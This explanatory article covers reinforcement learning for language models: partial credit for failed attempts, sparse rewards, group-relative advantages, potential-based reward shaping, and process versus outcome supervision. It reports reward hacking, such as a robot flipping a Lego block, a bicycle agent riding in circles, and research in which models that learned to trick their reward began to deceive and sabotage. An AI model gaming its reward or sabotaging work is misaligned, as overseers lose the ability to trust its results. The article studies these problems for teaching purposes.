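# Rewarding promising but unsuccessful attempts in AI training

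## What does it mean to reward a failed attempt?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries a task many times, a person or a program scores each try, and the training procedure adjusts the system to do more of what scored well. Developers use this method to teach robots to walk, programs to play Go, and language models (AI systems that produce text) to solve mathematical problems and write software. It works poorly when success is rare. If every try fails and every failure gets the same score, the system can't learn from the scores. The trainer can instead give some credit to a failure that seems to lead toward a solution, much as a teacher gives marks for the working behind a wrong answer. This can speed up learning a great deal, but it can also teach the system the wrong thing.

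### The training loop

Researchers call the system in training the *policy*. A policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Given a problem, a language model might produce one solution with probability 1 in 10 and another with probability 1 in 10,000. An *attempt* is one complete try at the task. A *judge*, which may be a person, a trained model or an ordinary program, scores the attempt. The *overseer* is the person, team or AI system that decides what earns a reward.

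*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a loop of this kind. At each training step, the language model received 32 questions and made 16 attempts at each. Simple programs scored the attempts by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or by running code on a set of test cases. A score that depends only on the final result of an attempt is called an *outcome reward*. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between designated markers, but the reasoning itself could take any form. Over the whole run, the model's accuracy on a set of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

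After the scoring comes the update. DeepSeek had introduced its update rule, group relative policy optimization, a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the model made 64 attempts at each question. The usual method at the time trained a second model to predict the policy's scores and used the predictions as a baseline. The group-relative method drops the second model and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. The result of the comparison is the attempt's *advantage*:

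advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of its group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a problem, and one is correct and scores 1 while the other seven score 0, for an average of 0.125. *NGRPO* (2025) works through this case and gives the correct attempt an advantage of +2.47 and each failure −0.35. All seven failures get the same penalty, even if one is a sound argument with a slip in the last line and another is nonsense.

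### When every attempt fails

Now suppose that all eight attempts score 0. Every score equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the policy doesn't change. (The same happens when all eight succeed, but then there is less left to learn.) A *sparse reward* is one earned so rarely that the policy learns nothing from most attempts. This difficulty is older than language models. In the mountain car problem, a standard reinforcement learning exercise since the 1990s, a car with a weak engine has to back up one slope to gather enough speed to climb the other. In the usual version, it gets no information about the goal until it first happens to reach the top.

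*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a group of attempts is useful for training, meaning that it contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this probability for a group of G attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, which is close to G × p when p is very small. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of eight is useful about 0.8 percent of the time, so the trainer has to run roughly 125 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to get one useful group.

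| Success rate per attempt | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 16 | Useful groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Liao and colleagues point out that the goal need not be flat in such cases. With unlimited attempts, the trainer could still see which changes to the policy would help, but the small sample hides them. More attempts therefore help, but at a success rate of 1 in 1,000, even 64 attempts per problem leave about 94 percent of groups without effect. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes that the updates that do occur at low success rates are noisy, because they depend on the one or two attempts that happened to work.

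This situation is common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and found that it solved fewer than half of them even once in 32 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that more than 35 percent of questions gave no learning signal in its training runs, and that the pattern also appears with larger models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the share at 28 to 45 percent of training batches, counting cases where every attempt succeeded. Across 245 training runs, they also found that those with the most groups of attempts giving no signal early on tended to end with the lowest accuracy. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs differed in model size and problem difficulty, either of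 which could cause both the missing signal and the low accuracy.

Some methods restore a training signal without judging which failure was better. One is to skip groups that give no signal and draw other problems, though Liao and colleagues observe that this tilts the training toward easier ones. Another is to add an imaginary attempt to the calculation. *NGRPO* adds a perfect score to every group, so that eight real failures each get the same negative advantage, about −0.33. A method by He and colleagues also adds imaginary scores, and they report gains of 4 to 6 percentage points in accuracy. But these methods push the policy away from all eight failures equally, even if one was nearly right. Favouring that attempt over the others requires judging the failures themselves.

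### Two meanings of promise

Calling a failed attempt promising means predicting that it will lead to success, which could happen in two ways. Someone could continue the attempt from where it stopped and complete it. Or the trainer could train the policy on it so that later attempts succeed more often, perhaps on quite different problems.

The best attempt to continue may not be the best one to train on, as a hypothetical example shows. A policy has to find its way out of a building within a time limit, and each attempt takes place in a new building. In one attempt, it turns left and right at random and happens to be two steps from the exit when time runs out. In another, it follows the wall and keeps track of dead ends, but then goes through a door that locks behind it and ends up in a sealed cellar. The random walk would have succeeded with two more steps, but training on it makes random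 turning more likely, which doesn't help in the next building. The methodical search can no longer succeed, but training on it would teach the policy a method that gets it out of most buildings. A judge who scored both attempts by their final distance from the exit would correctly favor the random walk for continuing, but would also mistakenly favor it for training.

The same split appears in real training. Qu and colleagues gave their policy the opening lines of human-written solutions to problems it could not solve, and it then reached the correct answer much more often. Yet training the policy to imitate those same solutions worked poorly. The openings were not the policy's own failed attempts, but they show that text can be useful to continue from even when it is a poor training target.

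Finished attempts that can no longer be rescued can also be worth training on. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to imitate a larger model's solutions, using only those with a wrong final answer. One task was Countdown, in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Before training, the small models solved 0 percent of the problems, or at most 16 percent when shown four worked examples. After training on only wrong solutions, they solved 16 to 21 percent, compared with 34 to 38 percent after training on correct ones.

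The content of the failures made a large difference. On competition mathematics, one of the small models solved 12 percent of the test problems before training and 19 percent after training on ordinary wrong solutions. Accuracy fell to 8 percent when the training solutions came from a model that had deliberately filled them with errors, such as invented formulas and false lemmas. Chandra and colleagues conclude that ordinary wrong solutions contain many valid steps, and that the small models learned from those. They also think a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write, and their experiments do not fully separate the two explanations. *Hint Tuning* (2026) also finds value in wrong answers. It compared training on 1,000 unfiltered attempts with training on the 421 correct ones, and found that the filter had mostly removed long, exploratory attempts at hard problems.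 The unfiltered set was also more than twice as large, which must account for some of the difference in results.

### Three ways to favour a failed attempt

A trainer who thinks a failed attempt is promising can *reinforce* it, which means changing the policy to make similar attempts more likely. The usual tool is *partial credit*, a reward above the minimum for a whole attempt that did not succeed. (A judge can also score individual steps, which is called a *process reward*, and adding rewards for approximations to the goal is called *shaping*.) Under the group-relative formula, the size of the credit hardly matters in a group with no successes. Suppose that seven attempts score 0 and one near miss gets 0.1. Because the average and the standard deviation scale with the credit, the near miss gets an advantage of +2.47, the same as if it had scored 0.5 or fully succeeded. The effect therefore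 depends mainly on which attempt the judge picks, and a bad pick can be worse than none. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewarding partly correct outputs can hold learning back when the policy produces them much more often than correct ones.

The trainer can also leave the policy unchanged and *keep the attempt as a starting point for further search*. For example, the trainer might store a half-working program for later attempts to continue or modify. Evolutionary search, which improves a population of candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection, often relies on such archives. Keeping an attempt is a smaller commitment than reinforcing it, which changes how the policy behaves on other problems. If the stored program turns out not to help, the trainer has lost some computing time and can delete it.

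Finally, the trainer can *reuse the attempt as training data for another task*, one at which it succeeded. A failed proof of a theorem may contain a complete proof of some smaller statement. Chandra and colleagues mention earlier work on automated theorem proving that extracts such sub-proofs from failed proofs and trains on them. The trainer doesn't have to guess whether the failure was promising, because a proof checker can confirm that the smaller proof is valid. It is still uncertain whether practice on the smaller statements helps with the theorem.

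In the building example, the random walk that stopped two steps from the exit is worth keeping and the methodical search is worth reinforcing. The methodical search would also be a correct answer to a request to find the cellar.

### The intended solution

So far success has meant passing the judge's check, but an overseer usually wants the task done in a particular way, called the *intended solution*. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, and it learned to flip the red block over. The article compares this to a student who gets the right answers by copying another student's homework and learns nothing. Earning a high reward in a way the overseer did not want is called *reward hacking*.

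A passing score often doesn't show whether a model found the intended solution or a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that both do well on test examples that resemble the training examples, and the shortcut fails only on new kinds of cases. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found a similar problem with written reasoning in experiments on grade-school mathematics. On the hardest problems, 31.6 percent of correct answers came with invalid reasoning, and more than half of the invalid reasoning passed every check of form and arithmetic. The model may still have done something sensible internally that its written steps did not reflect, so the figure does not show that a third of the correct answers were luck.

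Chandra and colleagues give an example in which a model seems to have reached the right answer by luck. A student must choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. There are 9 possible programs. The model got 9 by adding 3 + 3 + 3, but it counted some programs twice and left others out. The researchers judged four of ten solutions with right answers from this model to be fundamentally flawed, and six of ten with wrong answers to have only minor faults. The samples are small, but they are enough to show that an outcome reward can credit bad reasoning and penalise reasoning that was nearly sound.

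Another reason for overseers to care about method is that cheating may spread beyond the tasks where the policy learned it. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports Anthropic research in which models that learned to trick their reward system also began to engage in deception and sabotage.

An overseer who credits only failures that resemble a familiar method will also sometimes pass over a better one. DeepSeek deliberately left its model's reasoning unconstrained, hypothesizing that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. Krakovna and colleagues cite move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal. They see that move and the flipped Lego block as two ends of one spectrum of unexpected solutions, with no objective way to draw the line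 between them.

So the overseer of a hard task has many failures, few or no successes, and a check that some wrong methods can pass. When does favouring a failed attempt that seems to lead toward the intended solution help the policy reach that solution? When does it slow the policy down, or train it to produce attempts that only look promising?

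## Can progress be rewarded without changing the goal?

Animal trainers often reward promising failures. According to *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner first used the word *shaping* for this in an article called "How to Teach Animals". To teach a pigeon to peck a spot, Skinner first gave it food whenever it turned slightly toward the spot. Once the bird did this often, he held back the food until it moved toward the spot, then until it came closer, and finally until its beak touched the spot. The chance of a peck may be close to zero at the start, so a trainer who rewarded only pecks might never get to feed the bird. Because the trainer keeps raising the standard, the pigeon can't keep getting food just by turning.

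Computer scientists borrowed the idea and ran into trouble when they kept the standard fixed. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving toward the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The program learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because it earned rewards on the part of each circle that headed toward the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

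### Two bonuses in a corridor

A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, is enough to reproduce the problem on paper. Each attempt starts in cell 0 and ends when the policy reaches the exit in cell 4 or has taken 40 steps. At every step the policy moves one cell forward or one cell back. Each step subtracts 1 point and reaching the exit adds 10, so the best attempt takes 4 steps and scores 6.

Now the trainer adds 3 points for every step toward the exit. A step forward and a step back lose 2 points and earn 3, for a net gain of 1. Pacing back and forth for all 40 steps therefore scores 20, more than the 18 points for walking straight out. The highest score comes from pacing for 36 steps and walking out in the last 4.

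Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the bonus and gave a form that avoids them. The trainer assigns a number to each *state*, meaning the situation at one moment, such as the cell the policy is in. (For a language model, the state is the problem plus the text written so far.) This number is the state's *potential*, written Φ, and it serves as a rough estimate of how good it is to be there. For a step from state s to state s′, the bonus is

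bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less with each step of delay. If γ is 1, delay doesn't matter and the bonus is the change in potential. The policy gains points when it moves to a better state and loses the same number when it moves back.

In the corridor, let the potential be 3 times the cell number while the attempt is running and 0 once it is over. A step forward then earns 3, a step back loses 3, and a round trip earns nothing.

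| Attempt | Task reward alone | Plus 3 per forward step | Plus potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight out | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Pace between cells 0 and 1 until time runs out | −40 | 20 | −40 |
| Walk to cell 2, then pace between cells 2 and 3 until time runs out | −40 | 23 | −40 |
| Pace for 36 steps, then walk out | −30 | 36 | −30 |

The last column matches the task reward. Walking straight out brings three bonuses of 3, then a bonus of −9 on the final step, because the potential falls from 9 to 0 when the attempt ends.

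The factor γ closes a smaller loophole. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the trainer leaves it out of the bonus. A step from cell 0 to cell 1 adds 3, and the step back subtracts 3, which is discounted to 2.7 because it comes one step later. Each round trip therefore still gains 0.3. With the full formula, the step forward adds only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which the discounted loss of 2.7 on the way back cancels.

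### Why the best policy stays the best

The proof for a whole attempt takes a few lines. Suppose that the attempt passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, where it ends. With discounting, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). Every potential between the start and the end cancels the same way, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is 0 at the end, the total is −Φ(s₀). A policy doesn't choose where its attempts start, so the bonus changes every policy's expected total by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. *HarnessMDP* (2026), a paper on training the software that steers language-model agents, states the theorem in this form, but its experiments set the potential to 0 throughout and reward only the quality of the final result.

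Ng and colleagues' result also has a proof that works state by state, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected total that a policy can get by taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. This total consists of the immediate reward R and the best that can follow:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

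Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and on the right add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the original equation with Q − Φ in place of Q and R plus the bonus as the reward. Adding the bonus therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. Klassen points out that the same identity holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly the best with the bonus is also nearly the best without it.

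The potential does not have to be accurate, because wrong estimates do not change the best policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to let an AI model that reads images estimate how close a state is to the goal. When attempts have limited length, the best policy is sure to stay the same only if the potential is 0 in every state where an attempt can end.

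The paper adds that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes over time, while *Length Value Model* (2026) cautions that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly when the potential changes together with the policy. Both can be right, because the amounts cancel as long as the trainer subtracts the same potential when the policy leaves a state that it credited when the policy arrived. They no longer cancel if the trainer re-estimates the potential in between and subtracts the new figure.

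Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any bonus without the potential-based form changes which policies are best in at least one task. Such a bonus may still be harmless in the task at hand, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people sometimes misread the converse as requiring all useful bonuses to take this form. *Reward Shaping* notes that the proof assumes an environment without restrictions on which states can follow which. A trainer who knows the particular task can safely use a wider range of bonuses, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out all the reward changes that keep the best policies the same in a given task.

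### What a failed attempt keeps

The total of −Φ(s₀) depends on where the attempt started, not on how far it got. In the corridor, a policy that times out in cell 2 ends with the same total as one that times out in cell 0, because when the attempt ends it loses the 6 points of bonus it collected on the way. The policy loses its bonus this way even when it succeeds.

In the training loop of *DeepSeek-R1*, a potential-based bonus added to the score of a whole attempt would therefore have no effect. All 16 attempts at a question start from the same state, so each attempt's bonuses add up to the same total (with γ equal to 1). The group-relative update subtracts the group's average score, which removes the bonus. If all 16 attempts fail, their scores are still tied. The bonus can affect training only if the update credits each step separately.

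Partial credit for a whole output therefore falls outside the theorem. Giving a near miss 0.1 lets a failed attempt keep some of its potential at the end, which violates the theorem's conditions. This changes the objective and can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy succeeds once in 100 attempts and otherwise produces nonsense, while another never succeeds but always produces a near miss. The first averages 0.01 under outcome reward and the second averages 0. With a credit of 0.1 for near misses, the second averages 0.1 and the first still averages 0.01. A trainer might still prefer the second policy, expecting a little more training to turn its near misses into successes, but the theorem doesn't support that prediction.

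The same goes for bonuses at milestones. Suppose the trainer in the corridor gives 3 points the first time the policy enters each cell. Pacing no longer earns extra points, but an attempt that fails in cell 2 still gets 6 more points than one that fails in cell 0. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, makes this point about one-time bonuses. It considers bonuses given at every step more dangerous, because they can favour longer attempts or delay the end of the task. Ng and colleagues included milestones in the potential. In one of their test problems, a program had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal, and the potential rose with each flag it collected.

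Many trainers reward progress without a guarantee that the best policy will stay the same. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) criticizes Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which a language model designs the reward, for using frequent rewards that are not potential-based. If the language model gets the reward wrong, the best policy can change, and the paper cites experiments in which this happened.

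### Credit that comes sooner

If the bonus adds nothing to the total, it can only help by changing when rewards arrive. In the corridor, it rewards each step forward immediately. Without it, the policy gets 10 points at the exit, and the training algorithm has to determine which earlier steps deserve the credit.

How much this helps depends on the potential. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is the highest total reward a policy can expect from there. In the corridor, leaving the time limit aside, this is 6 points in cell 0, 7 in cell 1, 8 in cell 2 and 9 in cell 3. A step from cell 0 to cell 1 loses 1 point and raises the potential by 1, so it nets 0. A step back from cell 1 to cell 0 loses 1 point and lowers the potential by 1, so it nets −2. The last step into the exit loses 1 point, earns 10 and lowers the potential by 9, so it also nets 0. The policy no longer has to plan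 ahead, because every step toward the exit scores 0 and every step away from it scores −2.

In a task that scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, the ideal potential of a state is the chance that the best policy would still succeed from there. This chance measures how promising the attempt is to continue, and the bonus for each step is its progress, meaning the change in that chance. Trainers rarely know these chances, but they can estimate them for the current policy by continuing from the same state many times and measuring how often it succeeds. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) applies the idea to Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a mathematical proof. The potential would rise along a correct proof, drop sharply at the first error and stay flat after it, so only the step with the error would be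 penalized. Because the true chances are unknown, the paper uses this to illustrate good credit assignment and claims no guarantee.

The bonus also has the same effect as a better first guess. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two learners of a common type that keeps a table of estimates for the value of each action in each state. One receives the bonus and starts with every estimate at, for example, 0. The other receives no bonus, but its estimates for each state start at that state's potential. After each step, each learner adjusts its old estimate by a fraction of its *error*, which is the reward plus the best estimate for the next state, minus the old estimate.

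On the first step in the corridor, from cell 0 to cell 1, with γ equal to 1, the learner with the bonus gets −1 for the step and +3 as a bonus. Its estimates for both cells are 0, so its error is +2. The learner without the bonus gets only −1, but its estimates start at 0 for cell 0 and 3 for cell 1, so its error is also +2. Wiewiora proved that the two errors are always equal if the learners go through the same experiences. If the learners choose their actions by comparing the estimates within a state, as almost all methods do, they also behave identically.

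A trainer with a wrong idea of promise therefore gives the learner a mistaken starting belief, which experience corrects, though this can take a long time. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks in which a learner has to reach a goal. If the starting estimates are too low, the time needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In a predictable environment, estimates that start too high keep the growth polynomial, which is far slower. So a trainer who gives low potentials to the states on the only route to the goal can greatly delay its discovery, even though the best policy has not changed.

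The practical gains vary. Ng and colleagues substantially reduced learning time on small grids with a potential based on distance to the goal. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a humanoid robot learning to walk and found that it sped up learning only marginally. Its main advantage was that the results depended less on the size of the bonus, which made it easier to tune. A language model differs much more from Wiewiora's tabular setting than either of these cases does. Its training also usually stops long before it reaches the best possible policy, so the theorem's guarantee about which policy is best doesn't settle which one a limited training run will find.

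### Partial credit as a temporary hint

In an essay on reward engineering, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests another way to keep the goal fixed. He considers tasks in which almost all possible outputs are equally terrible. If an AI system has to write an email, for example, almost every string of characters is nonsense. Making the reward easier to earn could guide the system toward good behavior step by step. Christiano thinks this basic idea is important, but that changing the reward function is conceptually the wrong way to carry it out.

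Instead, the trainer should keep the task definition unchanged and treat the extra reward as a *hint* to the learning algorithm. The algorithm mostly optimizes the hint early in training, then *anneals*, or gradually shifts, toward the true reward. Christiano's examples of hints include partial credit for behavior that looks promising, shaping rewards, and demonstrations of success. He hopes that learning algorithms will eventually learn how to use such information on their own.

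This covers much more than the theorem does. A hint can be partial credit for a whole output, and it can favour the wrong policy for a while, because it doesn't last. The simplest version scores each attempt as

score = (1 − w) × true reward + w × hint

and lowers w from 1 to 0 during training. Researchers have since tried fading out a process reward in this way.

Under the group-relative update, however, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the credit in any group without a success. On the hardest problems, where the hint matters most, lowering w would therefore have no effect until w reached 0, when the hint's influence would vanish. To fade the hint gradually, the trainer would have to scale down the advantages or stop dividing by the standard deviation.

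Annealing also depends on the hint bringing the policy within reach of real successes before the hint fades. If the policy has started to succeed by then, training can continue on the true reward alone. If it has only learned to produce near misses, every attempt scores 0 again, so the update has no signal and can't undo the habits the policy learned from the hint.

### How people hand out rewards

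Both approaches assume the trainer can write down a rule for the bonus. But people who reward a learner by hand usually don't follow the potential-based rule. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked 39 people to help train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. After each move, participants responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers looked for *positive reward cycles*, loops that return the dog to its starting point with a net gain in reward.

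When people trained a dog with praise and scolding, the responses of 36 of the 39 participants contained at least one loop that gave the dog a net reward. One six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden, earned +1.20 on average. Most participants should have been able to see the problem, since 35 of them said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. About as many people rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, as rewarded only correct moves. A dog rewarded for any step onto the path could collect rewards just by walking back and forth.

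In a further experiment, 180 people used feedback to train learning programs. Some programs were designed to maximize their total reward, while others treated each response as a sign of what the trainer wanted. Participants could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind to go into the house. The reward-maximizing programs stayed outside to collect more rewards on the path. Their trainers did not cut those rewards, and gave slightly more to the programs that planned ahead and were therefore best at exploiting the rewards. Simulated trainers that rewarded only entry into the house and punished wrong moves could teach every program, so the task itself was not too hard.

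Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards mainly to communicate. A trainer who gives a dog a treat on the path means "that was right" and expects the dog to understand it that way. If an overseer trains a policy to maximize the sum of such rewards, the policy may learn to collect them repeatedly without reaching the goal, as the bicycle did. The remedies are to give smaller rewards for intermediate steps or to penalize moves away from the goal enough to cancel the gain. A potential-based bonus applies that penalty automatically.

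People do adjust their rewards as a learner improves, though often not enough. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier experiment by the same group, had 37 people train one dog over eight simulated days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance so that it seemed to learn, and on the last day it walked the loop. Rewards for correct steps had shrunk by then but were still positive, and 24 of the 37 trainers gave the dog a net reward for the loop. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) found a related change in 104 pairs of people who taught and learned a game by text message. Teachers began by describing what was good or bad in the game and turned to praise and criticism as the learner's score improved.

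In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether trainers' feedback depends on a learner's past performance or whether trainers simply get tired of giving rewards. Each participant first watched a virtual dog perform badly, acceptably or well for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the acceptable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. On a scale from −50 to 50, the first step of this route received an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been acceptable and −10.8 if it had been good. On average, people rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise.

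MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles an *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average in the same state. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 if the policy nearly always picks the worst action, and about −5 if it nearly always picks the best. A trainer who gives feedback this way rewards an imperfect action while it is an improvement and penalizes it once the policy usually does better. The results only partly fit this account. A dog that repeats its usual behavior should get feedback near 0, but people gave it −18.3, which suggests they were also comparing the dog's behavior with the route they wanted.

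The researchers built a training method called COACH on this idea. It uses each response from the trainer directly to make the latest action more or less likely. It does not train the policy to seek future responses, so the policy has no incentive to repeat a cycle of rewarded actions. The researchers used COACH to teach five behaviors to a small wheeled robot. An older method, TAMER, treats feedback as a fixed rating of each action, and with it the robot could unlearn a behavior when its trainer stopped praising it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw images in the video game Minecraft.

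Group-relative training of language models has a similar property, because it also compares each attempt with what the policy currently does. A near miss that earns partial credit gets a positive advantage if the other attempts in its group earn nothing, and a negative one if they succeed. Once successes appear, the policy can move beyond near misses without the trainer lowering the credit for them. But if every attempt in a group is an equally good near miss, the policy doesn't change, whereas Skinner would have stopped feeding the pigeon until it came closer.

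## Should trainers judge the steps or the result?

When a language model writes out its reasoning, a judge can score the final answer or the steps that lead to it. A problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, shows how the two scores can disagree. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing. How many masks does he use in two days?

| Case | Solution | Outcome reward | Share of steps correct | 1 if every step is correct |
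|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day; there are two days, so 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, unsound reasoning | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day; there are "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, sound approach | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day; there are two days, so 6 × 2 = 14 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, unsound reasoning | 3 + 2 = 5 masks a day; add the two days, so 5 + 2 = 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

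Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) report the solution with "2 days in a day" in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. It came from a model they had trained to get right answers. The other three solutions are hypothetical. An outcome reward gives full marks to both right answers and nothing to either wrong one. Counting correct steps gives the lucky answer and the slip in arithmetic the same score. If every step must be correct, the lucky answer loses its reward, but the slip still scores 0. A process reward therefore favours a promising failure only if the trainer credits the steps separately or adds up their scores.

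A policy trained on the sum of its step scores can learn to write long arguments that are mostly correct and still invalid. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) considers an argument of 100 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of being correct. On average 99 steps are correct, but the argument holds only if all 100 are, and the chance of that is about 37 percent. Emadi proposes starting with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and shifting toward requiring every step to be correct as the policy improves. This resembles Christiano's idea of a hint that fades.

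An argument can't reach a wrong answer if every step is correct, so a promising attempt fails either because it contains a slip or because it follows a reasonable line that leads nowhere. Labelling instructions differ on how to judge these dead ends. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first step that was false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. The labelling guide in *VersaPRM* (2025), a paper on step judges for several subjects, counts a step in the wrong direction as good if it is accurate, easy to verify and a logical thing to try. In the earlier building example, the methodical search ended when a door locked behind the policy. Going through that door would be a mistake under Uesato and colleagues' rule but could be a good step under the *VersaPRM* guide.

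### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K in two ways. For outcome supervision, they showed the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They then trained the model on the solutions with the right final answer, and ran this cycle five times. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. For every test problem, each model wrote 96 solutions and gave its most common answer.

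The researchers also trained two judges to help choose among the 96 solutions. One learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would reach the right answer. The other learned from human labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct.

| Policy trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
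| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Outcome-trained judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-trained judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step-trained judge | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Its own solutions with the best scores from the outcome-trained judge | Outcome-trained judge | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Outcome supervision nearly matched process supervision on final answers, but more of its right answers contained mistakes in the reasoning. The size of this gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. Outcome supervision's rate was 19.8 percent, but it would be 7.9 percent if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7 percent if one was enough. For the model trained on human solutions, the range is 4.8 to 18.0 percent. The annotators checked only solutions with right answers,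 so the experiment did not measure how many wrong answers came from nearly sound reasoning.

The final answers were about equally good because bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number in grade-school mathematics, so keeping the solutions with right answers mostly keeps sound ones. The solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning teach the policy some of that reasoning, but this doesn't lower its score when the test checks only answers. Training on human solutions avoids most of these flawed examples.

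The outcome-trained judge's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking whether a step looks right was easier for the judge than working out the final answer. This would explain why a policy trained on the judge's scores made fewer reasoning errors than one trained directly on right answers (5.5 percent against 12.4 percent).

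They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes when it should carry over. The paper considers a judge that writes out its reasoning before predicting whether a solution succeeded. If its predictions are accurate and success depends closely on the correctness of the steps, its reasoning must contain information about the steps. The reasoning may lack this information if the judge can predict the outcome from surface features, or if correct steps and success are only loosely linked.

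Outcome labels took far less work to produce. Uesato and colleagues put them at one to four tokens (words or parts of words) per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution. To train the step judge, annotators compared each solution with a reference and marked the first major mistake. The researchers removed about a fifth of the data because of disagreement or ambiguous problems, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. The difference in labelling work grows with longer tasks. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an AI compliance assistant that reasons through 12 legal steps. Process supervision needs a label for every step, while outcome supervision needs only the final verdict.

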